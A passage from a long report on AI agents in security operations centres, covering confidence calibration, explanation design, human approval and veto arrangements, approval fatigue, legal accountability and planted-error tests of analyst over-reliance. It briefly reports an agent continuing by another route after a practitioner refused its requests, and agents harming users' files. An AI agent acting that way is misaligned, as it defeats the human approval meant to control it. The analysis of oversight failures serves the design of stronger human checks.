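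The correction has to use the centre's own alerts because it depends on the base rate. If a vendor calibrated the illustrative tool where a quarter of alerts are real, it would correctly display 86%, because 86% of the alerts it flags there are attacks. At the illustrative centre, where 1% of alerts are real, the correct figure is 16%.

A well-calibrated tool isn't necessarily useful. At a centre where 1% of alerts are real, a tool that gave every alert a 1% chance of being real would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anybody find an attack.

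Language models can state how confident they are, but designers should check that confidence before displaying it to analysts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. After it learned the right answers, it also wrote the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes. The task is far from security work, but the result is a reason to be sceptical when an agent explains its own mistake convincingly. Only a test on new alerts can show whether the agent still makes that mistake.

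Even a well-calibrated figure leaves open what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, link it to the costs of the two possible errors. Their threshold for passing an alert on has the same form as the one for isolating a machine: the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is

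p = 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%

An analyst who sees "12%" may read it as "probably harmless" and close the alert, even though she should pass it on under these costs.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect on a public set of network traffic with two simple detectors. They used fixed thresholds in place of real analysts: 50% as the baseline, 70% for an analyst who acts only on high confidence, and 1/11 for one who sees calibrated confidence with a recommendation based on cost. The cost column counts each missed attack as ten false alarms.

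| Detector | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 1/11, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 1/11, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

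The low threshold reduced the cost by more than 80% for both detectors, but it also raised false alarms by half or more, which would be a serious burden in a centre that already can't keep up. The simulation changed the threshold and the calibration together, so it can't separate their effects, but much of the gain probably comes from the lower threshold alone. A further safety rule, which passes on any alert with a calibrated confidence between 45% and 55%, never made a difference because all of those alerts were already above the 1/11 threshold. It is still unknown whether real analysts would follow such a display, and Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 people to find out.

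The ratio of ten to one is also only an example, and a centre that copied it could miss real attacks. At the illustrative centre, a ten-minute check costs $10, so the ratio would put the cost of a missed attack at $100. The tool flags 98 unusual-login alerts each day, of which four (4%) are real. The ratio implies a threshold of about 9%, so the centre would close all 98 alerts and miss the four real ones. If a missed attack costs $1,000 on average, the threshold falls to about 1% and analysts should examine all 98. An analyst needs to see both the probability that an alert is real and the threshold for investigating it, as in a display such as "4%, investigate anything above 1%".

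### What analysts want and what helps them

Analysts seem to have little interest in how the model works. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 practitioners and interviewed 24 (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). Most interviewees wanted to see the indicators first, such as a malicious web address or the origin of an email, and then the next steps. They rarely mentioned using feature graphs during triage. They also wanted local context, such as whether the user had ever opened that file at that hour, and a timeline that connected related alerts.

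Analysts also ask chatbots for help with reading the evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common subject, at 31%, was understanding a command.

Rastogi and colleagues also found that participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One said that extra information with 60% accuracy would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when the tool was wrong. This holds only if analysts can recognise the other 40%, and an explanation that merely seems relevant doesn't help them do that.

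Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They coded interview statements as high or low trust, converted the codes into scores from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores for each level of detail. The curve summarises what analysts said about trust, but they did not measure how much analysts relied on a tool as the detail increased. The advice to show a short version first and let the analyst open the rest is still sensible.

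One of their own sample explanations shows how a good story can mislead. It turns three log entries into an account of an attack: a failed login as "admin", a switch to full administrator rights, and an outbound connection. It then labels the sequence with a technique from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. But that technique involves the Windows command shell, and the log comes from a Linux machine. The account also starts with "brute-force access", though the log shows only one failed attempt and no successful login over the network. A reader who has the three log entries beside the explanation can spot both problems.

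Few experiments have tested with security staff whether a style of explanation improves decisions. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The first style displayed confidence with bars and shading, and the second gave a rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which showed participants what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals also had sliders for trying other values. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let participants open a rationale beneath it.

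| Style | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | NASA-TLX workload (out of 100) | "Trust calibration" (out of 100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most effort. For the illustrative centre's 118 flagged alerts, the hybrid would take less than five minutes a day longer than the rationale, and a gain of eleven percentage points in accuracy would far outweigh that extra time.

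The results are preliminary, as Rajhans acknowledges. With only 96 decisions for each style, the hybrid and the counterfactual differed by about four decisions, which was not statistically significant. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of them is better than none. The "trust calibration" column is misleading because it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the tool, and a high score could equally reflect misplaced trust. Measuring calibration would require comparing people's reliance on the tool with its actual errors.

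Rajhans's recommendations also came from a fixed template with consistent logic. When a language model writes "I would have closed this alert if the address were known", that statement may itself be false. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) presents a design for checking suspected money laundering that tests such statements by changing the fact in question and running the case again. The system shows the counterfactual only if the decision changes and the rationale and citations change with it.

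### When checking costs less than redoing the work

There is a serious case against adding explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, because most explanations don't let the person verify the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers about a document. Those who also got an explanation from a language model relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting errors than those who had only the document. They didn't report any special trust in the explanation, but having it seemed to increase their trust in the AI.

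Much of this evidence concerns text that justifies an answer, but other kinds of support can have the opposite effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation were each associated with less reliance on incorrect answers.

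Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, which fits both results. In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often they followed wrong advice, and explanations made them follow it less often in some conditions. On this account, an explanation helps when checking it is clearly easier than solving the problem alone. If checking is just as hard, people skip it and may still find the explanation reassuring.

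Suppose an agent's verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, and each wrong verdict an analyst accepts later creates an hour of extra work for her. Accepting a verdict unchecked then adds three minutes of work on average, so she has good reason to spend two minutes checking it but not ten minutes redoing the investigation. If the agent improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, the average falls to 1.2 minutes, and even the two-minute check takes more time than it saves. So as an agent becomes more reliable, its explanations have to become quicker to check, or analysts will stop checking them.

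The analyst's interest also differs from the centre's. An hour of her time costs far less than a successful attack, so a check can be worthwhile for the organisation even when it isn't for her. This is another reason to make checks quick and easy, because that asks less of busy analysts.

Quick checks also help with the alerts that the tool closes. At ten minutes each, the illustrative centre's analysts have time to check only one in six of the 1,882 alerts closed each day. At two minutes each, they could check 1,560, or five in six. Better evidence on the screen would let the centre check as many of these alerts as hiring dozens more analysts would, provided that the shorter check still catches the errors.

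Checking the cited evidence won't catch every error, because it can't reveal what the agent never looked for. In the false outbreak, an analyst could confirm every record of rapid file encryption and still approve isolating the 40 machines that raised alerts. The records were genuine, but the agent hadn't checked whether the IT department had installed the program. An explanation therefore has to list what the agent did not check. For a claim that something is absent, such as "no other logins from this address", it also has to include the search itself, so that the analyst can see whether the search covered the right machines and dates.

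### One alert explained badly and well

Suppose that in the invented case of the suspicious login and the large data transfer, the agent has locked the employee's account, which it may do by itself for an ordinary user. A poor explanation might read:

> Critical threat: account takeover. The agent found highly unusual login and network activity consistent with stolen credentials and data theft. Confidence: 97%. The agent locked the account to protect the organisation.

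The analyst can't check any of this without redoing the investigation. The text gives no times, addresses or records, its adjectives add alarm but no information, and nobody knows where the 97% comes from. It would also read much the same if the employee were in a hotel abroad and the transfer were a backup.

A better explanation of the same alert is longer, but the analyst can stop reading as soon as she has what she needs. The phrases in brackets stand for links that open the record or repeat the search.

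| Part | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Locked M. Weber's account at 02:33. The lock ends at 03:33 unless you extend it. |
| Evidence for an attack | 14 failed logins from 203.0.113.7 between 02:10 and 02:14, then a successful one (login records). No earlier login from this address in 90 days (search). Weber's laptop sent 6 GB to 198.51.100.20 at 02:31 (network record). The IT department's schedule lists no backup to that address (schedule). |
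| Evidence against | Weber also logged in from a new address after several failures in March, and analysts judged that alert harmless (ticket). |
| Not checked | Whether Weber is travelling, because the agent can't read the travel calendar. Which files left the laptop. |
| What decided it | The data transfer. In a second run without it, the agent left the account open (test run). |
| Track record | Analysts confirmed 4 of the last 98 unusual-login alerts as attacks. There is no separate figure for logins followed by a large transfer. |
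| Next step | Phone Weber. If nobody answers, extend the lock and find out which files left. |

The language model can choose which records matter and suggest the next step, but ordinary software should copy the times, addresses and amounts from the logs, calculate the track record and carry out the second run. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a similar division of labour, in which the model may cite only items from a fixed bundle of evidence, and a separate verifier checks the sources, numbers and dates and sends faulty drafts back. The display should also mark any text that an outsider could have written, such as a file name, since an attacker may have put it there to mislead the agent or the analyst.

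Suppose the transfer was a backup to a server that the IT department set up the previous afternoon. With the poor explanation, the analyst would have to find the transfer, look up the address and think to ask about backups, while the screen shows a critical threat. With the better one, she sees that the verdict depends on the transfer, opens the backup schedule and notices that it was last updated a week ago. She then identifies the 6 GB transfer with one call to the IT department and resolves the question about the login with a call to Weber.

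## Deciding where a person approves, vetoes or reviews

In Weber's case the agent locked the account first and an analyst checked the lock afterwards. The centre could instead have made the agent ask for permission, or announce the lock and wait for an objection, or lock the account and leave any check to a monthly audit. The analyst could see the same evidence under all four arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody answers, as is quite likely at 02:33.

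### What happens when nobody answers

| Arrangement | What the person sees | If nobody answers | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action (human in the loop) | A request with the evidence for it | Nothing happens, and an intruder keeps working | Requests pile up, or the analyst approves them unread |
| Veto window (human on the loop) | A notice that the agent will act shortly | The action goes ahead | The window closes before anyone has read the notice |
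| Action, then prompt review (human on the loop) | A completed action, with the evidence and a way to undo it | The action stands until it expires or somebody complains | Analysts review late, or leave a wrong action in place |
| Periodic audit (human out of the loop) | A sample of past actions and closed alerts | The agent repeats its mistakes | The sample misses rare errors, or finds them too late |

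If nobody answers an approval request within a few minutes, the software should pass it to a second analyst, and then to whoever is on call. If the request still expires, the log should record it as unanswered rather than refused, because "refused" would make it look as though somebody had judged the action wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a veto window for medium-risk actions, with about 30 seconds to cancel. An analyst who needs four minutes to check a request can stop something absurd in that time, such as isolating every machine in the finance department, but she can't find out whether Weber is travelling. A longer window gives her time to check but also gives the intruder more time to move. Because the action goes ahead if nobody cancels it, a veto window is a poor choice for anything irreversible.

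With prompt review, an employee whose account is wrongly locked loses working time until an analyst reverses the lock. Ten minutes is a nuisance, but a lock that lasts until lunch takes half a day's work. Reviewers may also hesitate to undo an action, because leaving an account locked looks like the cautious choice. A centre can test for this by comparing the share of locks that analysts reverse with the share of alerts that are false. In the illustrative centre, only 4% of unusual-login alerts are real, so analysts should reverse about 96% of the locks that follow them. If they reverse only half, many of the reviews are a formality that leaves wrong locks in place.

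An audit of a random sample catches common errors but usually misses rare ones. The illustrative tool closes about 13,000 alerts a week, of which seven are real. A random sample of 200 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the seven. But if the agent started mishandling 5% of its closures, perhaps after a software update, a sample of that size would contain about ten examples.

### Why approval fails under load

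Approval before action is the arrangement that depends most on how busy people are. Suppose one analyst decides on requests and can handle 15 an hour, or one every four minutes. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a request and its decision, including the four minutes of work:

average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

When 10 requests arrive an hour, a request takes 1 / (15 − 10) of an hour, or 12 minutes. When 14 arrive, it takes 1 / (15 − 14) of an hour, or 60 minutes. A 40% rise in arrivals therefore makes the delay five times as long. The analyst's spare time for catching up after a busy spell falls from 20 minutes an hour to four.

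| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Share that take more than half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 13 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 14 | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 15 or more | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

A typical fast-moving criminal reaches a second machine in about half an hour, which is also how long the average approval decision takes when 13 requests arrive an hour. If an intruder needs only four minutes, approval is too slow even when no other requests are waiting.

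The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are quick but a few take very long, that one analyst handles them in order, and that this continues long enough for the average wait to settle. Real waits can be shorter or longer. If every request took exactly four minutes, the average waits would be 8 and 32 minutes instead of 12 and 60. A shift that began with an empty queue would end before the average reached an hour. Waits can be longer when attacks produce requests in bursts. In the false outbreak, 40 machines raised alerts at nearly the same time. If the agent had asked about each one separately, the last request would have waited two hours and 40 minutes.

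The illustrative centre has about five flagged alerts an hour. If each alert led to one request, one approver could answer within six minutes on average. If the agent instead asked separately to lock the account, isolate the laptop and block the outside address, there would be 14.75 requests an hour, and the average response time given by the formula would rise to four hours.

At 14 requests an hour, adding a second analyst to the queue cuts the average wait from 60 minutes to about five. If the first analyst worked alone but spent only two minutes on each request, the average would fall below four minutes. A manager who tracks only waiting times couldn't tell this apart from a real improvement, even if the analyst had stopped reading the requests.

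### How often people approve

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without paying close attention. The available measurements come from coding assistants and everyday software agents, because nobody seems to have published approval rates for containment requests in a SOC.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that vendors shouldn't take repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

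In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's payment server. But even if the refusal rate tripled, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

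*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually let through about 40% of the seven. An automated reviewer let through roughly 46%, so it had no clear advantage over them.

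The two experiments' results probably differ partly because bad requests were more common in Yan's. They made up more than a third of the requests, and participants saw only 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and wrong containment requests would become rare if an agent improved. The prompts also differed. Yan described each action in plain language, whereas coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the approval step had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever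 that script contains.

The university analysts often overruled their agent, but together they averaged only about one ticket a day, so their results are weak evidence of how an analyst who gets 14 requests an hour would behave.

### Making approval work

The first remedy is to ask operators for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three steps. Fixed rules first block whatever the agent must never do, further rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The centre has to set these rules itself, and they have to allow or block actions rather than refer them back to a person. Yan also tested a version in which participants wrote a rule for each kind of action: allow, never or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. The number of prompts fell from 18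 to about 11, but participants let through around 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% when they reviewed each action individually. Rules written to avoid prompts can also be far too broad. According to Anthropic, nearly half of the people who use its agent from the command line have written standing permissions, many of them loose enough to allow almost any command.

Grouping related requests also reduces the load. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that present a whole plan for one decision instead of prompting at each step. If the illustrative agent combined its three requests about Weber (the account, the laptop and the address), the approver would again make about five decisions an hour. Even if the longer request took six minutes to check, the average time would be about 12 minutes instead of four hours.

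People may also examine plans more closely than individual requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of that difference must come from taste, since a user can dislike a plan that isn't dangerous. In a SOC, though, grouping requests can reveal patterns that are hard to see when each request appears separately. Forty separate requests to isolate a machine look like 40 infections. If one request lists all 40 machines and shows that they run the same program, which first appeared this morning, the analyst should ask the IT department whether it installed the program. But an analyst could overlook a payment server in a long list, so the software should always put protected machines in a separate request.

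Each request should state the effect of the action and how to undo it. "Isolate PAY-01" is easy to approve by reflex, while "Disconnect the payment server. Card sales will stop, and reconnecting takes two minutes" at least tells the analyst what she is about to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that prompts show whether users can recover from an action. A refusal, like any other guardrail, should cover every route to the same outcome. One practitioner interviewed for that paper had refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route, without knowing whether it was still within the limit.

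**Temporary containment**, a reversible step that the agent takes at once, gives a person time to decide on anything permanent. For the payment server, the agent might block only the connection to the suspicious outside address while card payments continue. This wouldn't stop an intruder with a second way out, but it might stop the theft for the ten minutes an analyst needs. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, likewise separates reversible from irreversible steps. A second agent checks the evidence before any reversible containment, and irreversible network changes always wait for a person.

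**Two-person approval** suits the few actions that could do the most damage, such as wiping many machines or permanently disabling an administrator's account. It also stops an intruder who has stolen one analyst's password from approving such an action alone. It is a weaker check on the agent than it seems. If two people each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as the testers did, and their errors were independent, together they would catch only about 25%. As with a second model, the second person should decide without seeing the first one's answer and should preferably know something the first doesn't. For the payment server, the second person could be the manager responsible for online sales. Because finding two people takes longer, the centre should let one person approve a temporary isolation and require two only to make it permanent.

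**Night cover** determines whether anyone is available to approve actions for much of the week. A team that works ten hours a day from Monday to Friday is absent 70% of the time. About a fifth of the centres in Crowley's 2025 survey do not run around the clock. Keeping one seat filled at all hours takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call analyst is cheaper, but if she needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the decision takes about 20 minutes.

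A centre can also vary the degree of automation by time of day. At three in the morning, isolating an office laptop harms almost nobody and waiting for a person takes longer than it would by day, so there is more reason to let the agent act. But if customers shop at night, isolating the payment server would still disrupt their purchases. Its owner has to decide in advance whether the agent may isolate it when nobody answers, because there will be no time to discuss it then.

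### The dispute over waiting for people

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza of Google Cloud told a security conference in March 2026 that a person in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Google Cloud sells automated security products, but two of the people who agreed with him buy them. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that companies rely least on the controls that depend on human behaviour, and that human approval is not a long-term solution for operations at scale. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said that his company had already removed people from some high-confidence uses.

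*Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* argues that approval has already become a formality, because a reviewer can read ten outputs a day closely but will approve whatever arrives when there are 100,000. Its publisher, Thoughtworks, a consultancy that advises on building AI-native systems, still calls human oversight essential and objects only to using it as the sole control.

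The case for keeping people involved rests on context and accountability. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant argues that evidence is scattered across tools, that ambiguous signals need human judgement, and that an organisation has to be able to justify decisions with business consequences. BlueVoyant sells managed security services, so it too has an interest in the answer. According to IT Brew, Erez Yalon of the security vendor Checkmarx doubts that most organisations are mature enough to remove people. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, though he thinks he may have to prepare for it as criminals adopt the technology.

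Much of this disagreement disappears once the speakers name specific actions. Khalfan's "high-confidence use cases" and Petrillo's decisions with "real business impact" are probably different things, so a company could follow both men's advice. The remaining question is whether the person approving an action has information that the agent lacks. Someone who can phone the IT department, or who knows that tomorrow is the busiest shopping day of the year, can catch errors that the agent can't. If they have only the agent's report, their approval delays the action without adding a real check. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes an agent that ranks containment options by urgency and business impact in about half a second but still needs human approval. The agent can account for downtime in its ranking only to the extent that someone has recorded the costs.

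*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some support to each side. It simulates a security centre and compares ways of responding to a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the centre contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the model isolated machines when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged benign and left the rest to people. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the centre contained only 17 cases. Two of the automatic version's 16 daily actions were also wrong, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident.

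The reviewers were simulated, with delays typical of working hours, so the experiment doesn't test real judgement. Letting the model isolate machines made the response fast, but letting it close alerts as well caused some attacks to be missed. The debate tends to treat these two kinds of delegation as one. A centre could let the model isolate machines and restrict its power to close alerts, though the simulation didn't include that combination.

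According to IT Brew, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposes that a company log the AI's decisions, have people judge whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement approaches 100%. This is better than guessing, but people can agree with a wrong decision, particularly if they see the AI's answer first. A single score also hides errors on rare but important actions. An agent could agree with analysts on 99% of its decisions and still be wrong about every payment server. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. That seems right for the gravest actions but too sweeping for actions on laptops.

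### Who answers for a wrong action

Suppose an analyst approves the isolation of the payment server during the false outbreak, and the company loses $100,000 in sales. The company is answerable to customers and regulators whether a person or a system made the decision. Two European laws make this explicit. Under NIS2, the cybersecurity directive for important sectors such as energy, transport and health, a company's management body must approve and oversee its security measures, and can be held liable if the company breaks these rules. The details depend on each country's legislation. DORA, the equivalent regulation for banks and other financial companies, gives the management body final responsibility for technology risk. It also keeps a bank fully responsible for meeting its own obligations when it buys a service from a vendor.

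A mistake by the company's own agent may also be reportable. Under NIS2, an event that compromises the availability of a service is an incident even if no attacker is involved. If the incident is significant, the company has to send an early warning within 24 hours.

A named leader in the organisation should decide which actions the agent may propose, how many requests one analyst handles and what the prompt shows, and should sign the list of permitted actions. The signature matters most for actions that the agent takes alone, because otherwise no identifiable person is responsible if it wrongly locks an account at night. *SENTINEL-RL* lists what security chiefs ask before they authorise an autonomous agent: what false positives will cost, whether they can reverse its actions, how they can test containment safely, whether it will satisfy auditors and when a person has to step in. It makes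 sense for the leader to settle these questions before signing.

The analyst's position is the most uncomfortable. At the university, Banstola and colleagues found that a human analyst has to close the ticket and bear responsibility for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. Holding her responsible is fair if she ignored evidence on her screen, but much less fair if she had four minutes, 13 other requests were waiting, and neither she nor the agent could see the IT department's change records. Blaming her in that case would also leave the cause in place, and the next analyst would make the same mistake. The action log should therefore record the approver's name, what she saw and how long the queue was.

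How much the vendor owes depends mostly on the contract. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at one year's fees. If the cap were $60,000, the company would bear at least $40,000 of the loss even if the vendor accepted all the blame. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so it wouldn't cover the company's lost sales.

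### When the law requires a person

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

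Most SOC agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity, such as those that detect unauthorised access. Annex III also covers AI that monitors workers' performance or behaviour, but the draft excludes tools used purely to protect property and company assets.

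The words "solely" and "purely" matter because some agents do more than security work. An agent that monitors a water company's network for intruders and also monitors its pumps for dangerous faults has a safety role. An agent that reports on the analysts themselves may fall under the employment rules. Petrillo recommends using AI to flag "underperformance for leadership attention". Before switching on such a feature, a centre should ask a lawyer whether it makes the tool high-risk.

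Adding human oversight doesn't change a system's classification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its summary of the draft guidelines that the classification depends on what the system is for, and oversight is one of the duties that follow from it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

Data protection law may require human involvement even where the AI Act doesn't. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Locking Weber's account for an hour is unlikely to have such an effect, but locking a freelance courier out of the app she depends on for her living might well, if it lasted a week and nobody reviewed it. A token approval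 would not be enough, because European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so a centre should check the version in force before relying on these details.

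## Testing whether analysts trust the tool too much or too little

A centre can't judge whether its analysts rely on an agent sensibly by how often they agree with it. If the agent is right 95% of the time and analysts agree with 95% of its verdicts, they might be rejecting exactly its mistakes, or they might be accepting every mistake and rejecting an equal number of correct verdicts. To tell which, the centre needs cases where it already knows that the agent is wrong, and the surest way to get them is to plant them.

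### Planting errors and counting the responses

The centre takes past alerts for which it knows the correct verdict, attaches a wrong verdict to some, mixes these with correctly judged alerts, and records what each analyst decides. Each decision then falls into one of four groups.

| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
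| The agent is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Other analysts should judge the same alerts without advice, because people also make mistakes on their own. If 30% of analysts close a planted attack that the agent called harmless, and 20% close it without advice, the agent's verdict accounts for only ten of those 30 percentage points.

In a design that takes fewer resources, each person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used it with 46 dermatology physicians, who made 736 decisions with an AI that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They took the AI's advice in 64% of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right at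 first and the AI was wrong.

Those 17 decisions are 2% of all 736 but 35% of the 48 in which wrong advice could have done harm. A centre should report the second percentage, because the first will be small whenever the tool is usually right. For example, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from wrong AI advice in 0.2% of observations, or 12 of 5,264. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in at least 10% of the cases where they could have.

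People who commit to an answer tend to rely less on the advice that follows, as Liu and Gao note in their summary of the research. If analysts normally see the agent's verdict first, a test that makes them answer before seeing it will probably underestimate how much they rely on it.

The test should record what the analyst does as well as what she concludes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, breast imaging trainees changed the patient's treatment to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. An analyst could likewise write "probably a backup" in the ticket and still approve the lock that the agent recommends.

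Asking analysts how much they trust the tool is no substitute for testing whether they follow its wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI (0.61 versus 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale) but followed wrong advice less than half as often.

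The planted errors must also be convincing. When the physicians in Chanda's study thought that none of the cited sources supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the apparent support may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a centre that plants only crude errors will probably overestimate its analysts' ability to catch the tool's mistakes. Some of the planted verdicts should cite a genuine record that seems to fit, such as a backup schedule for a different server.

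### Microsoft's randomised trial

Chowdhury and Tanvir point out that few studies have measured how an AI's signals change what security analysts escalate. The most useful one here is Bono's trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, most of which turn out to be harmless.

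Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and randomly divided them into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails in a single session.

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.
- The aware group (56) had the same order and also saw each verdict with a short rationale. Bono told them that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its harmless verdicts about 95%.

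The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible rationales. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the rationale that the agent had written for a real one. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The other 23 verdicts were correct.

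The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts would have agreed anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
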